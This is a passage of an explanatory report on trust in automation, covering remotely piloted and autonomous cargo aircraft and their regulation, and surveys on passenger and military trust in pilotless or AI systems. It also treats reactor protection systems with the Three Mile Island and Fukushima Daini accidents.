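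The radio reached 98.2% over the last three test days. Its maker had upgraded it by then, but the Caravan was also flying different approaches, so the upgrade may not fully explain the result. An onboard radar would keep working without any link.

NASA has hired Reliable to study these failures. AOPA's *Flying the pattern with robot 208B* lists lost links and weak or missing GPS signals among the scenarios. AVweb's *NASA, Reliable Robotics Begin Autonomous C208 Trials* says the trials will end with a flight without a pilot on board. The two failures are especially dangerous together, since jamming could cause both and leave the aircraft without an accurate position when nobody can help it.

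### The rules

The American flights at Houma and Albuquerque belong to a federal test scheme, the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program. (eVTOL stands for electric vertical takeoff and landing, though the Caravan is not electric and does not take off vertically.) In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation chose eight projects across 26 states. Some use ordinary piloted aircraft, while the department describes Albuquerque's project as a focused attempt at early advances in autonomous operations.

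For three years, the FAA will ease restrictions on aircraft it has not yet certified so that it can study them in real operations, according to FLYING's *Elroy Air's Autonomous Chaparral Delivers Lunch on A-to-B Flight*. *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026) reports that companies may sell some services before certification. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) says the FAA will use the data to write new regulations.

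The programme should be good at exposing faulty procedures, such as those that cause confusion between remote pilots and controllers, but it is far too small to prove that the aircraft are safe. If ten uncrewed aircraft each flew 500 hours a year for three years without a fatal accident, those 15,000 hours would show with 95% confidence only that such accidents happen less than once in 5,000 hours. American private flying has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, and showing that uncrewed aircraft match that rate would take about 300,000 hours without one.

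Smaller drones come under different rules. Since 2016 the FAA has required the pilot of a small commercial drone to keep it in sight unless the agency grants an exception. In August 2025 the agency proposed a general rule, Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight. It would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying no higher than 400 feet. The operator would need a supervisor and flight coordinators but no licensed pilot, and the drone would have to give way to aircraft that broadcast their position. The proposal goes further than the Caravan programme in removing the legal requirement for a pilot, but a loaded Caravan weighs more than 8,000 pounds and cruises thousands of feet up, so it would still need its own approval.

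Drones are flying farther. The FAA has cleared the company Skyways to fly one beyond the pilot's sight from Louisiana to a Shell platform in the Gulf (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Clears Skyways Drone for BVLOS Flight to Shell Gulf Platform*). A Purdue University heavy-lift drone flew 50 miles in Indiana (Ryan, 2026, *Heavy-Lift Drone Completes 50-Mile Flight in Indiana Corridor*).

ICAO's operating rules for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft took effect on 26 November 2026, but each country still has to issue the licences and certificates they require. The rules cover aircraft that a remote pilot can manage in flight, so they don't allow international flights in which nobody can intervene.

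### Why cargo and empty country come first

A crash of an uncrewed cargo aircraft can kill only people on the ground or in another aircraft. Leaving out mid-air collisions, the expected number of deaths per flight hour is roughly

$$D=\lambda\,(N+\rho A)$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of crashes per hour, $N$ the number of people aboard, $\rho$ the number of people per square mile below, and $A$ the area the wreckage hits. This assumes that everyone aboard and everyone in that area dies.

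Suppose an aircraft crashes once in 100,000 hours and its wreckage covers 20,000 square feet, or about 0.0007 square miles. In a million hours it would crash ten times. With no one aboard, those crashes would kill about 0.07 people over a rural area with ten people per square mile, and about 21 over a suburb with 3,000 people per square mile. With nine passengers aboard, they would kill about 90 people even over the rural area. The passenger aircraft would need a crash rate some 1,300 times lower to match the expected deaths from the unoccupied aircraft there.

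European rules for riskier drone flights use similar reasoning. Operators must assess how many people are below and how much air traffic is nearby, and must use stronger safeguards as either increases. Sparse traffic particularly helps the Caravan, because it is weakest at detecting other aircraft.

Reliable's planned routes only partly fit this description. They link Albuquerque with Santa Fe and with Durango in Colorado, so the aircraft would cruise mostly over thinly populated land. But every flight would start or end at Albuquerque's airport, which handles more than five million passengers a year, and accidents are most likely during takeoff and landing. Flights to oil platforms fit better, since the route is over water and each flight could spare a helicopter crew the trip.

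Remote piloting could also save money. Small freight flights carry little cargo to cover a pilot's pay, and supporters cited by FreightWaves say that pilots are in short supply. A remote pilot could fly one aircraft after another instead of waiting at a small airport for the return load. Supervising several aircraft at once, as Wisk plans, would save more, but more than one could have an emergency at the same time. Demand is also uncertain. AIN reported that Elroy's backlog of more than 1,400 aircraft consists of non-binding agreements.

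### Aviation's timetable

As of December 2026, the United States permits demonstrations of large uncrewed cargo aircraft and allows some commercial service within the integration programme. Drones can fly beyond their pilots' sight with FAA approval. Two Chinese operators hold certificates to carry paying passengers without a pilot aboard, but airliners still need two pilots.

Most of the announced dates are for more testing. The FAA planned further demonstrations through the end of 2026, and the integration programme should run until about 2029. Elroy expected to complete its first production aircraft in late 2026. Wisk is aiming to certify its air taxi around the end of the decade. The military may start using these aircraft sooner. The Pentagon has already judged Reliable's uncrewed system airworthy for military operations. DroneXL (2026) reported that Air Force flight demonstrations would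 begin in 2026, before the aircraft carries supplies in the Indo-Pacific.

Earlier forecasts of service were usually too optimistic:

| Forecast | Year made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EHang passenger flights in Dubai from July 2017 | 2017 | No regular service began |
| Air taxis in New Zealand within about three years, from Wisk's forerunner Kitty Hawk | 2018 | None by 2021, and Wisk is still testing |
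| Airliners with one pilot at the controls in 2027 at the earliest | 2022 | EASA has withdrawn the date |
| Test flights at Albuquerque from August 2026 | 2026 | The FAA announced the first in October |

The last of these comes from HSToday's *Transportation Secretary Duffy Showcases Next Generation of Autonomous Flight in New Mexico*, and a two-month slip is small compared with the others. Predictions about the flying itself have sometimes been too cautious. I-Connect007's *Reliable Robotics Remotely Pilots Aircraft from Private Control Center* reports that when Reliable first flew a Caravan from a control centre, a former head of aviation at the freight company DHL Express said it had come years before many in the industry expected. Fortune (2020) reported that by 2020 Reliable had landed a Caravan automatically and its rival Xwing had flown one autonomously with a pilot ready to take over.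 Joby bought Xwing's autonomy business in 2024. Joby's 2026 crossing was far longer, but still had a pilot in the cockpit.

The slowest remaining step is certifying a large aircraft to fly among other traffic with nobody aboard. The FAA is still developing standards for uncrewed aircraft over 55 pounds, according to FLYING's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Help FAA Test ACAS X*. In September 2025 Reliable called the lack of a complete system for avoiding traffic a "critical gap" and said it had not applied to certify the Caravan as an uncrewed aircraft, partly because key technologies lacked validation. According to the Albuquerque announcement six months later, the FAA had accepted the company's certification plans. Those plans probably cover the autopilot in a Caravan with a pilot aboard, which would let Reliable sell the automation years before the FAA allows routine flights with an empty cockpit.

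## What passengers and soldiers trust: surveys and experiments

Even if regulators allow an aircraft to carry passengers without a pilot aboard, passengers must still decide whether to get in. Soldiers make a similar choice when they call for an air strike close to their own position. Researchers have mostly studied both groups with questionnaires, which measure what people expect they would do.

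### Passengers and the distant pilot

Chancey and Politowicz, in *Public Trust and Acceptance for Concepts of Remotely Operated Urban Air Mobility*, tested how the pilot's distance affects trust. The two NASA researchers recruited 200 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read one of five descriptions of an air taxi, assigned at random, and then answered questions on scales from 1 to 100. The averages were:

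| Who flies the air taxi | Trust in the pilot or operator | Trust in the automation | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot aboard | 67.7 | 66.6 | 55.6 |
| Remote pilot, entirely responsible for one aircraft | 57.4 | 58.3 | 46.7 |
| Remote pilot of one aircraft, with help from automation | 61.5 | 61.9 | 56.6 |
| Remote operator monitoring many aircraft, able to take over | 60.6 | 63.0 | 53.0 |
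| Automation, with a remote manager who only sends it updates | 62.1 | 60.8 | 48.7 |

The differences in intention between groups could be due to chance, since all are smaller than the roughly 15 points needed to make chance an unlikely explanation. The remote pilot without automation scored lowest on trust and intention, and adding automation brought intention back to the level for a pilot aboard. That reaction would be sensible, because signal delay makes it hard to fly by hand from far away.

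Chancey and Politowicz found a clearer result when they estimated how much of the effect on intention passed through trust. Moving the pilot to the ground lowered trust in the pilot by 10.3 points, and their estimate implies that each point of trust went with about 1.28 points of intention:

$$-10.28\times 1.28\approx -13.2$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 24 points. The actual gap in intention was only 8.9 points, because other influences slightly offset the effect of trust. The calculation also assumes that trust causes intention, but the researchers assigned only the descriptions at random. Someone who would never ride in an air taxi might rate its pilot harshly for that reason.

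People were less willing to fly when one operator monitored many aircraft because they doubted how well the operator would do the job. Those doubts are reasonable, because several aircraft can need help at once.

Pilots who would fly near drones may care less about whether a person or a computer controls them. Ozyurek (2026), in *Collegiate Pilots' Willingness to Pilot an Aircraft in UAS Integrated Airspace*, asked student pilots how willing they would be to fly near remotely piloted drones and near fully autonomous ones. Ryan (2026), in *Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy*, reports no significant difference between the two, but the survey was small and could have missed a real difference.

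### A pilot on the screen

If passengers distrust a pilot they can't see, a video link might help. Johnson (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing User Trust in Urban Air Mobility Autonomous Passenger Systems*, gave 40 people two simulated air taxi flights over Chicago. The cabin display was off during the first flight. On the second, each person had one of four displays, with ten people to each:

- flight information only
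- the voice of a remote pilot, "Captain Wright"
- a video of the captain in a polo shirt and earbuds, in an office
- a video of the captain in a tie and epaulettes, with a headset, in a control tower

The same actor read the same script in all three versions with a pilot. Only the uniformed captain clearly raised trust in the aircraft. The clothes, headset and backdrop all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The groups were also small, and eight of the ten people who saw the polo shirt were women, compared with four of the ten who saw the uniform.

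The captain's uniform raised trust without making the aircraft any safer. The captain was a recorded actor who could not have intervened. Partway through the flight he assured passengers that all the aircraft's systems were working, which he could not have known.

### How many people would board

*Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025) describes a survey of 312 passengers and 15 professional pilots. Only 23% of the passengers would definitely or probably board a pilotless aircraft, and 61% were unlikely to. Yet 78% said they would be likely to fly on one if they had a better safety record than human-flown aircraft. These figures do not represent airline passengers in general, because 93% of the respondents were aged 18 to 34.

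Of the 15 pilots, 14 (93%) agreed that automation had improved safety, and 12 (80%) opposed removing pilots from the cockpit. These views are compatible, since automation may work best with a pilot there to catch its errors. But the sample was small, and about 70% of the pilots also saw pilotless aircraft as a long-term threat to their jobs.

Samuel Vance, then a researcher at St. Louis University, got a higher figure from 1,506 people in October 2013. As *Autonomous Airliners Anytime Soon?* (Vance, Bird and Tiffin, 2019) explains, respondents estimated how likely they would be to fly on a pilotless airliner, read one of 16 versions of a story set in a future with such aircraft, then estimated again. Their average estimate rose from 31% to 43%, and after the story 44% of them put the likelihood above 50%.

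Vance designed the stories to influence people, according to AVweb's *Behind The Unmanned Airliner Research Study*, so the 44% partly measures how persuasive the stories were. The sample was also unusual, because 72% of respondents worked in aviation, mathematics or science. Knowing about aviation did not necessarily make people keener, since AVweb's *Research* put the figure for the site's own readers at 36%.

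Vance and colleagues ran a revised version in 2018. Before reading any story, 53% of 1,021 American online workers put their chances above 50%. About two thirds of them were under 36.

Other surveys vary even more. Vance and colleagues reviewed earlier surveys by the researchers MacSween-George and Tam and by the bank UBS. AirlineRatings' *Public not so scared of autonomous aircraft* covers a survey commissioned by Ansys, an engineering software company. *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (Stewart and Harris, 2019) surveyed 117 people in Britain about airliners with one pilot.

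| Survey | What people had to imagine | Willing |
|---|---|---|
| MacSween-George, 2003 | Flying in an uncrewed aircraft | 10.5% |
| Tam, 2011 | A pilotless airliner | 13% |
| Tam, 2011 | An automated airliner with a backup pilot aboard | 78% |
| UBS, 2017 | Taking a pilotless flight | 17% |
| Vance and colleagues, 2018 | A pilotless airliner in the foreseeable future | 53% |
| Ansys, 2019 | An autonomous aircraft at some point in their lifetime | 70% |
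| Stewart and Harris, 2019 | A short flight with one pilot | 46% |
| *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft*, 2025 | A pilotless aircraft | 23% |
| *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft*, 2025 | A pilotless aircraft with a better safety record than human-flown ones | 78% |

Much of the variation comes from the scenario people are asked to imagine. The figure rose from 13% to 78% among Tam's respondents when the scenario included a backup pilot, and from 23% to 78% among the 2025 respondents when it included a good safety record. The time frame matters too, as Ansys's figure fell from 70% to 58% when the question was about the next ten years.

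Researchers also differ in how they treat undecided people. In the UBS survey, 17% were likely to take a pilotless flight, 54% were unlikely to, and 29% were neither. Nusca (2017), in *1 in 2 People Say They Won't Fly In a Fully Automated*, reported that the 54% "refuse to board", although that group included people who had answered only "somewhat unlikely". Vance's method classifies every answer as a yes or a no, so a person who answers 60% counts as willing.

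The respondents and sponsors differ as well. In the UBS survey, 27% of Americans were likely to fly, compared with 17% of respondents across all five countries. One sponsor, Ansys, sells software to aircraft designers. Another, the pilots' union ALPA, found in a 2018 survey that 81% of Americans opposed taking pilots out of the cockpit. Vance and colleagues drew a rising curve through six of these surveys, but changing the question can move the figure by more than the curve's entire rise, so the curve is poor evidence that attitudes have changed.

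Stewart and Harris tried to explain why some people were more willing than others to fly with one pilot. Willingness was predicted by three groups of answers, about the pilot's health and workload, trust in the technology, and the ticket price and airline's reputation. Together they correctly sorted 86% of respondents into willing, unwilling and unsure. This result is less impressive because eight of the 14 questions were themselves about willingness to fly under some condition, such as a half-price ticket.

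### Air strikes close to friendly troops

Joint terminal attack controllers direct aircraft onto targets from the ground, often near enough for a misplaced bomb to kill them. In 2014 and early 2015, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed about 450 of these controllers and the observers who help them find targets, and published the results in *Foreign Affairs* in 2017 as "Why Troops Don't Trust Drones".

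When the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high, almost 90% preferred a crewed aircraft. In scenarios that were dangerous for both the aircrew and the troops, 63% did. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one crewed A-10 attack jet than ten remotely piloted aircraft.

Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, replied that most controllers had hardly worked with armed drones. Howard had directed both kinds of aircraft in Iraq. They also objected to the A-10 question because it compared a much-loved aircraft with one that did not exist.

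They added that drones had caused only one documented friendly-fire incident among US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with dozens for crewed aircraft. This is weak evidence without the number of strikes each carried out. In the later campaign against Islamic State, drones carried out roughly 8% of the Air Force's strikes. If drones had the same share in the earlier wars and the same risk per strike as crewed aircraft, 24 incidents involving crewed aircraft would correspond to about two involving drones, and the difference between one and two could easily be luck.

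*Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), written by a team that included several Predator and Reaper pilots, cites demand for Reaper strikes as evidence of trust. In the battle for Sirte in Libya, over 70% of Reaper strikes were so close to friendly forces that the ground commander had to approve the risk, and some were within 25 metres. Controllers are unlikely to have asked crews they distrusted for such strikes.

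This shows that controllers were willing to use Reapers, but not that they would have chosen one over an equally suitable crewed aircraft. Anderson and colleagues say controllers wanted the Reaper for its small missile, which could hit one man in an alley where a fighter's bomb would also have killed people nearby.

Their criticisms of the survey's method are stronger. Observers are not certified to direct air strikes, and many of the Marine Corps's controllers fly crewed aircraft themselves. Schneider and Macdonald also found respondents by asking earlier ones for names, which tends to produce groups of like-minded friends. The question about "unmanned aircraft" could refer only to the Predator and its relatives, so it can't separate dislike of remote pilots from dislike of one design. Paul Scharre argued in CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) that better drones could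 overcome some of the troops' concerns, such as the pilot's narrow view of the battlefield.

Macdonald and Schneider (2018) replied in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* that they had studied what controllers preferred, not whether the controllers were right. They distinguished confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it.

The researchers also tested whether experience with drones builds trust in them. Controllers who had directed armed drones in combat did not differ significantly in their preferences from those who had not. Those with more than the average share of drone missions were slightly keener on drones, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 31% of the time. Support for drones was twice as high among those with more than average contact with drone crews, a difference that would arise by chance about 11% of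 the time. These results are too uncertain to show whether experience builds trust.

The survey is good evidence that many of these people preferred crewed aircraft in 2014, but it does little to explain why. An aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot aboard would allow a better test, because researchers could offer controllers the same aircraft, sensors and weapons and vary only where the pilot sits. In February 2022 the helicopter maker Sikorsky and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, flew one such aircraft, a Black Hawk, for about half an hour with nobody aboard. Flights like this test the automation but don't show whether troops would want it.

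### Officers and AI

In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) tested how the features of imaginary AI weapons and support systems affect military officers' trust in them. In October 2023, nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Navy war colleges each rated nine scenarios on a five-point scale of trust. Nine features varied at random across the scenarios, including the system's precision, its independence from human control and the number of civilians it would kill, so Lushenko could estimate the effect of each one separately.

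The officers trusted AI more when it was precise, when a person supervised it and when its task was non-lethal, such as gathering intelligence. They also gave weight to the protection of civilians and friendly troops, the success of the mission and compliance with international law. Trust fell sharply for systems that carried out strikes on their own.

Nearly 500 officer cadets took the same survey a month later. They were more trusting than the officers and more willing to accept a system that misidentified targets, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. Both groups were volunteers judging weapons from written descriptions. In the field, nobody would give them a reliable figure for precision, so they would have to estimate it from the cases they happened to see.

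### Why people abandon a better machine

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested how seeing a machine err affects people's willingness to rely on it. Participants used application records to predict how well business students had done, and could earn money for accuracy. Some first saw a statistical model's predictions and the actual results. Everyone then chose whether to bet on the model or on human judgement. Those who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than human judgement and many of them had just seen it outperform a person.

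Abandoning a machine after one error is a bad rule, because even a good machine will soon make one. A system that is right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 decisions:

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

People who had not seen an algorithm fail behaved differently in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Logg, Minson and Moore. In one experiment participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

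$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final guess}-\text{first guess}}{\text{advice}-\text{first guess}}$$

On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), participants averaged 0.45 when they believed the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they believed the same advice came from other people. This preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals took less notice of the algorithm than ordinary participants did, and were less accurate as a result.

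These results are compatible, because people may start out ready to follow an algorithm and then judge its errors more severely than their own. Like the professionals, pilots and controllers know the work and have their own judgement to rely on.

People are much more willing to use an algorithm when they can change its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to predict students' test scores. About a third chose to use a model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each one by up to ten percentile points. In a follow-up, a limit of two points worked almost as well. Participants who could make changes also predicted more accurately, because more of them used the model.

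This would suit a tool that ranks airports for a diversion, where the crew has time to think and several answers may be acceptable. It would be a poor fit for collision warnings, because a pilot who adjusts a TCAS climb order from 1,500 feet per minute to 750 gives up about half of the extra separation.

In all of these experiments, a mistake cost participants a little money at most. People may behave differently when an error could kill them, and the laboratory results can't show in which direction.

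### Does riding in a driverless taxi build trust?

Driverless taxis let the public try a machine whose failure could be fatal. Broderick (2026) reported in October, in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, that Americans were becoming more open to them. But 93% had not ridden in one by February, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026).

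Riding can therefore explain only a small part of national opinion. If all of those riders had been unwilling to use a driverless car before their first trip and willing afterwards, acceptance would have risen by five percentage points. Any larger change must have come from something else, such as news reports, friends' accounts or seeing the cars on the street. Comparing riders with everyone else would not show whether riding increases trust, because people who already trust the cars are more likely to try one. A fair test would offer free rides to people chosen at random.

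Highways News' *Britons 'cautious but curious' about driverless taxis* describes a British survey of 1,540 people in March 2026, when companies were preparing to launch services in London. Most people had heard of the taxis but were still cautious about them, and a clear majority wanted the government to act before services expanded. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

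Most Londoners, however, would be comfortable on a self-driving train or Tube, especially with a member of staff aboard, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology*. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since the city's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since 1987. But Londoners may simply have judged correctly that a train is easier to automate, because it runs on rails and can't veer into a cyclist.

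Beliefs about safety don't fully account for people's unease. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were uncomfortable with the cars, though they tended to believe the cars would one day be as safe as human drivers. They may think the cars aren't that safe yet, or they may dislike having no control even in a safe car.

The case for exposure is stronger when people can see the machine succeed at something they value, as F-16 pilots did when Auto GCAS saved their colleagues. A passenger in a driverless taxi sees only an uneventful trip, and most trips would be uneventful even in a much less safe car.

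### Trust without safety

A machine is trustworthy to the extent that it does its job reliably in the conditions it will meet. Trust is a person's attitude to the machine, and it can change while the machine stays the same, as it did with Johnson's uniformed captain. One participant in Stewart and Harris's focus groups admitted that good meals and a reclining chair would ease worries about flying with a single pilot.

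Measures meant to reassure people can also make them more wary. In some of Vance's stories the airline guaranteed $60 million in life insurance for each passenger, and in others $6 million. The larger sum lowered the share of people willing to fly by about 4.5 percentage points. Vance and colleagues suspected that readers found such sums hard to believe, but a large payout may also have made a crash seem more likely.

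Even a real safety record can produce more trust than it justifies. Ison surveyed 975 Americans for *Consumer Willingness to Fly on Advanced Air Mobility* and found that most were interested in flying on an electric air taxi but planned to wait until a few months after services began. If 100 air taxis each flew 2,000 hours a year, three months without a fatal accident would rule out only fatal accident rates above about one in 17,000 hours, roughly six times the rate in American private flying.

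Surveys that measure only the amount of trust don't show whether it is calibrated. To find out, researchers would need to vary a system's reliability and appearance separately and check whether trust changes only with reliability. The officers in Lushenko's study met part of this standard, because they trusted precise systems more. The passengers in Johnson's study could judge only by appearances. An air taxi company could give its passengers a better basis for trust by telling them how many other aircraft the pilot on the screen is watching and what that pilot can do if something goes wrong.

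## Nuclear reactors: automatic shutdown and the operator

Air taxi companies still have to persuade passengers to trust a machine in an emergency. Nuclear engineers decided decades ago to trust one to shut down a reactor. The reactor's protection system acts without waiting for the operators' approval, and they are not supposed to stop the shutdown.

It is easier to give a machine this authority over a reactor than over an aircraft, because a reactor has a fairly safe state that a machine can reach in seconds. Shutting down an aircraft's engines in flight creates an emergency, while stopping a reactor's chain reaction stops most of its heat production. Some faults also raise the power too quickly for a person to respond. The warning signs are physical quantities such as power, pressure and coolant flow, so engineers can set a limit for each one. Shutting down is usually right even when a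 false alarm is more likely, because a needless shutdown costs the owner some electricity sales, whereas failing to shut down when necessary can melt the fuel.

### Two votes out of four

*Reactor Protection System* (2008), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training manual, describes one such system. Four separate sets of sensors feed four channels, and each channel compares its readings with the limits. If any two channels show the same quantity at its limit, circuit breakers cut the power to the magnets that hold up the control rods. The rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. A power failure in the protection system also releases the rods, so the reactor does not keep running unprotected.

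Suppose that each channel has a probability $q$ of missing a real danger, and that the channels fail independently. The system fails only if at least three of the four miss it:

$$4q^3(1-q)+q^4$$

If $q$ is 1%, that is about one failure in 250,000 emergencies. If each channel also has a 1% chance of a false alarm at any moment, the alternatives compare as follows:

| Channels needed for a shutdown | Misses a real danger | Shuts down needlessly |
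|---|---|---|
| One, with no backup | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Two of three | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Two of four | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |

Two-of-three voting seems a good compromise except when a channel is being tested. Technicians test a channel by setting it to signal danger, and either of the other two can then shut the reactor down alone. With four channels, they can bypass the one being tested, and the other three still use two-of-three voting.

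These figures depend on the channels failing independently. If a maintenance mistake disabled all four channels once in 10,000 emergencies, it would cause about 25 times as many failures as all independent faults combined. The manual's design therefore uses different sensors for protection and for ordinary control. American rules also require backup equipment of a different kind, in case the main shutdown system fails.

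Reactors still shut down needlessly. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, found that protection-system trips were the second-largest group of reactor shutdowns in the period it studied, after those caused by problems with the water supply to the steam generators.

The limit on reactor power shows how engineers can divide authority unequally between an automatic system and its operators. The limit is normally about 10 percentage points above the current power. The system lowers it automatically when the power falls, but operators who are raising the power have to press buttons to raise the limit at each step, up to a maximum of 106.5%.

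### Half an hour without help

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. A standard approximation gives this decay heat as a fraction of the earlier power:

$$\frac{P}{P_0}\approx 0.066\left[t^{-0.2}-(t+T)^{-0.2}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the time since shutdown and $T$ is how long the reactor had run, both in seconds. After a year at full power, decay heat is about 6% of that power one second after shutdown, 1% after an hour and 0.5% after a day. Emergency pumps therefore have to start automatically too.

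*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that fast-developing faults should need no human intervention for about 30 minutes after the operators learn of them. European regulators have a similar rule for existing reactors, but they count the time from the start of the fault. If a fault goes unnoticed for ten minutes, the British version requires the equipment to cope for about 40 minutes.

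The rule lets operators act within the first half hour and start safety systems themselves, but the designer cannot count on them to do so. A reactor can fail in many ways that look alike at first, and the half hour gives people time to work out what is wrong. TCAS, by contrast, relies on a pilot to respond within five seconds. The nuclear rule covers the accidents that engineers design for. For more severe accidents, analysts can assume early human action if they show that it is realistic.

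The British principles also say that operators should be unable to "negate a correct safety system action". This is difficult to apply because an operator who cancels a safety action usually believes it is incorrect. A complete ban on cancelling safety actions would also leave operators no way to deal with a false activation that was damaging the plant. American rules for the newest plants let a plant break a licence condition in an emergency if public safety immediately requires it and no permitted action would protect people equally well. According to eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026), the official online text, a suitably licensed operator must approve the departure first.

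### Three Mile Island: turning off the right answer

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, was running at 97% power when the pumps supplying its steam generators stopped at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The steam generators could no longer remove enough heat from the reactor's cooling water, so the water's pressure rose. A relief valve opened, and eight seconds into the accident the protection system shut the reactor down. The valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping.

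After about two minutes, the falling pressure automatically started two emergency pumps, which injected around 1,000 gallons a minute. Within another two and a half minutes, an operator had switched one off and turned the other down, cutting the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

The operators thought the system had too much water. They were watching the level in the pressuriser, a tank of water and steam that keeps the coolant under enough pressure to prevent boiling. The reactor vessel had no water gauge. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explained that operators had learned to treat a high enough level in the pressuriser as a sign that the system had enough water. They had also learned never to let the tank fill completely, because they could then lose control of the pressure and damage the system.

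Normally the level was a good guide. With the valve stuck open, the pressure fell until water in the reactor boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. The gauge rose while the reactor was losing water. Other signs misled the operators too:

| What they noticed | How they explained it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve's light was off | The valve had closed | The valve had lost its opening signal but was stuck open |
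| The pressuriser was filling | There was too much water | Steam was displacing water from the reactor |
| The valve's drain pipe was hot | Heat remained from its earlier opening | Coolant was still escaping |
| The main coolant pumps were shaking | The pumps might break | They were pumping steam as well as water |

The reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of coolant in the first 100 minutes, or about 320 a minute. At full flow, the emergency pumps could have replaced three times that much, but the reduced flow replaced less than a third of it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that leaving the injection alone would have prevented the core damage, even with the valve open.

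The crew stopped the leak at 6:22 a.m. by closing a backup valve. By then the top of the core was out of the water, and the crew didn't turn the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour. The commission estimated that the metal tubes enclosing 90% of the fuel rods failed, and part of the core melted. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the two million people nearby received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and studies found no detectable health effects.

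The operators overrode the emergency pumps because they trusted a gauge and an indicator light and followed a rule from their training that worked in ordinary conditions, not simply because they were suspicious of automation. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the printer recording them fell more than an hour and a half behind. A different crew might well have done the same. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back emergency cooling after a relief valve stuck open and the pressuriser level rose. That reactor was at only 9% power, and the crew closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the NRC investigated, but neither told other plants what their operators should do.

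A person also ended the leak at Three Mile Island, by closing the backup valve. It is still unclear whose idea this was, but the manufacturer's representative had asked about the valve by telephone shortly beforehand, and one operator credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift. Someone who had not spent two hours defending the first explanation may have found it easier to consider another.

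### Fukushima Daini: improvising after the automation failed

At the Fukushima Daini plant in Japan, all four reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake of 11 March 2011. The tsunami that followed flooded equipment the automation needed, disabling the emergency cooling pumps for three of the reactors and the systems that carried their heat to the sea.

The operators used a pump that ran on the reactor's own steam and needed no separate cooling. They then lowered the reactor pressure and switched to a water system not designed for emergency cooling. They also sprayed this water into the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, to slow the rise in pressure there (Kawamura and Narabayashi, 2021, *Improved Nuclear Emergency Management System Reflecting Lessons Learned from the Emergency Response*). A day after shutdown, each reactor was still producing about 15 megawatts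 of heat, enough to boil away roughly 20 tonnes of water an hour. Adding water protected the fuel, but the heat stayed in the containment.

To remove that heat, the staff had to repair the flooded cooling systems. They searched the site in the dark during tsunami alerts, while colleagues found replacement motors, some of which came by military cargo plane. Masuda (2014), who ran the plant at the time, reports in *East Japan Earthquake on March 11, 2011 and Emergency Response* that about 200 people laid nine kilometres of temporary cable within a day, and that this would normally take 20 people more than a month. All four reactors were cold and stable by the morning of 15 March.

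Masuda and Kawamura worked for the plant's owner, so their accounts may make the response look better than it was. But the recorded water level at Unit 1 stayed above the fuel, and samples of its reactor water showed no sign of fuel damage. Daini was also luckier than Fukushima Daiichi, 12 kilometres to the north, where three reactors melted down. One outside power line at Daini survived, so its crews could still run some pumps and read their instruments. Engineers had also already identified the borrowed water system as a possible backup, so the response was not wholly improvised.

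The operators at Three Mile Island intervened in a working system less than five minutes into the accident, while the staff at Daini had days to replace equipment that had failed. The half-hour rule suits both cases because it leaves the first minutes to automation and relies on people for problems the automation's designers did not foresee.

### Where AI could help

AI tools that search technical documents or predict equipment faults are the easiest to introduce at a nuclear plant. Staff can check their output before acting, so even a tool that is often wrong can be useful. Suppose a tool monitors 2,000 components, 20 of which will fail next month. If it flags 18 of the 20 and 5% of the healthy ones, it will raise 117 alerts, of which only about 15% will be right. Inspecting 117 components is still much less work than inspecting 2,000.

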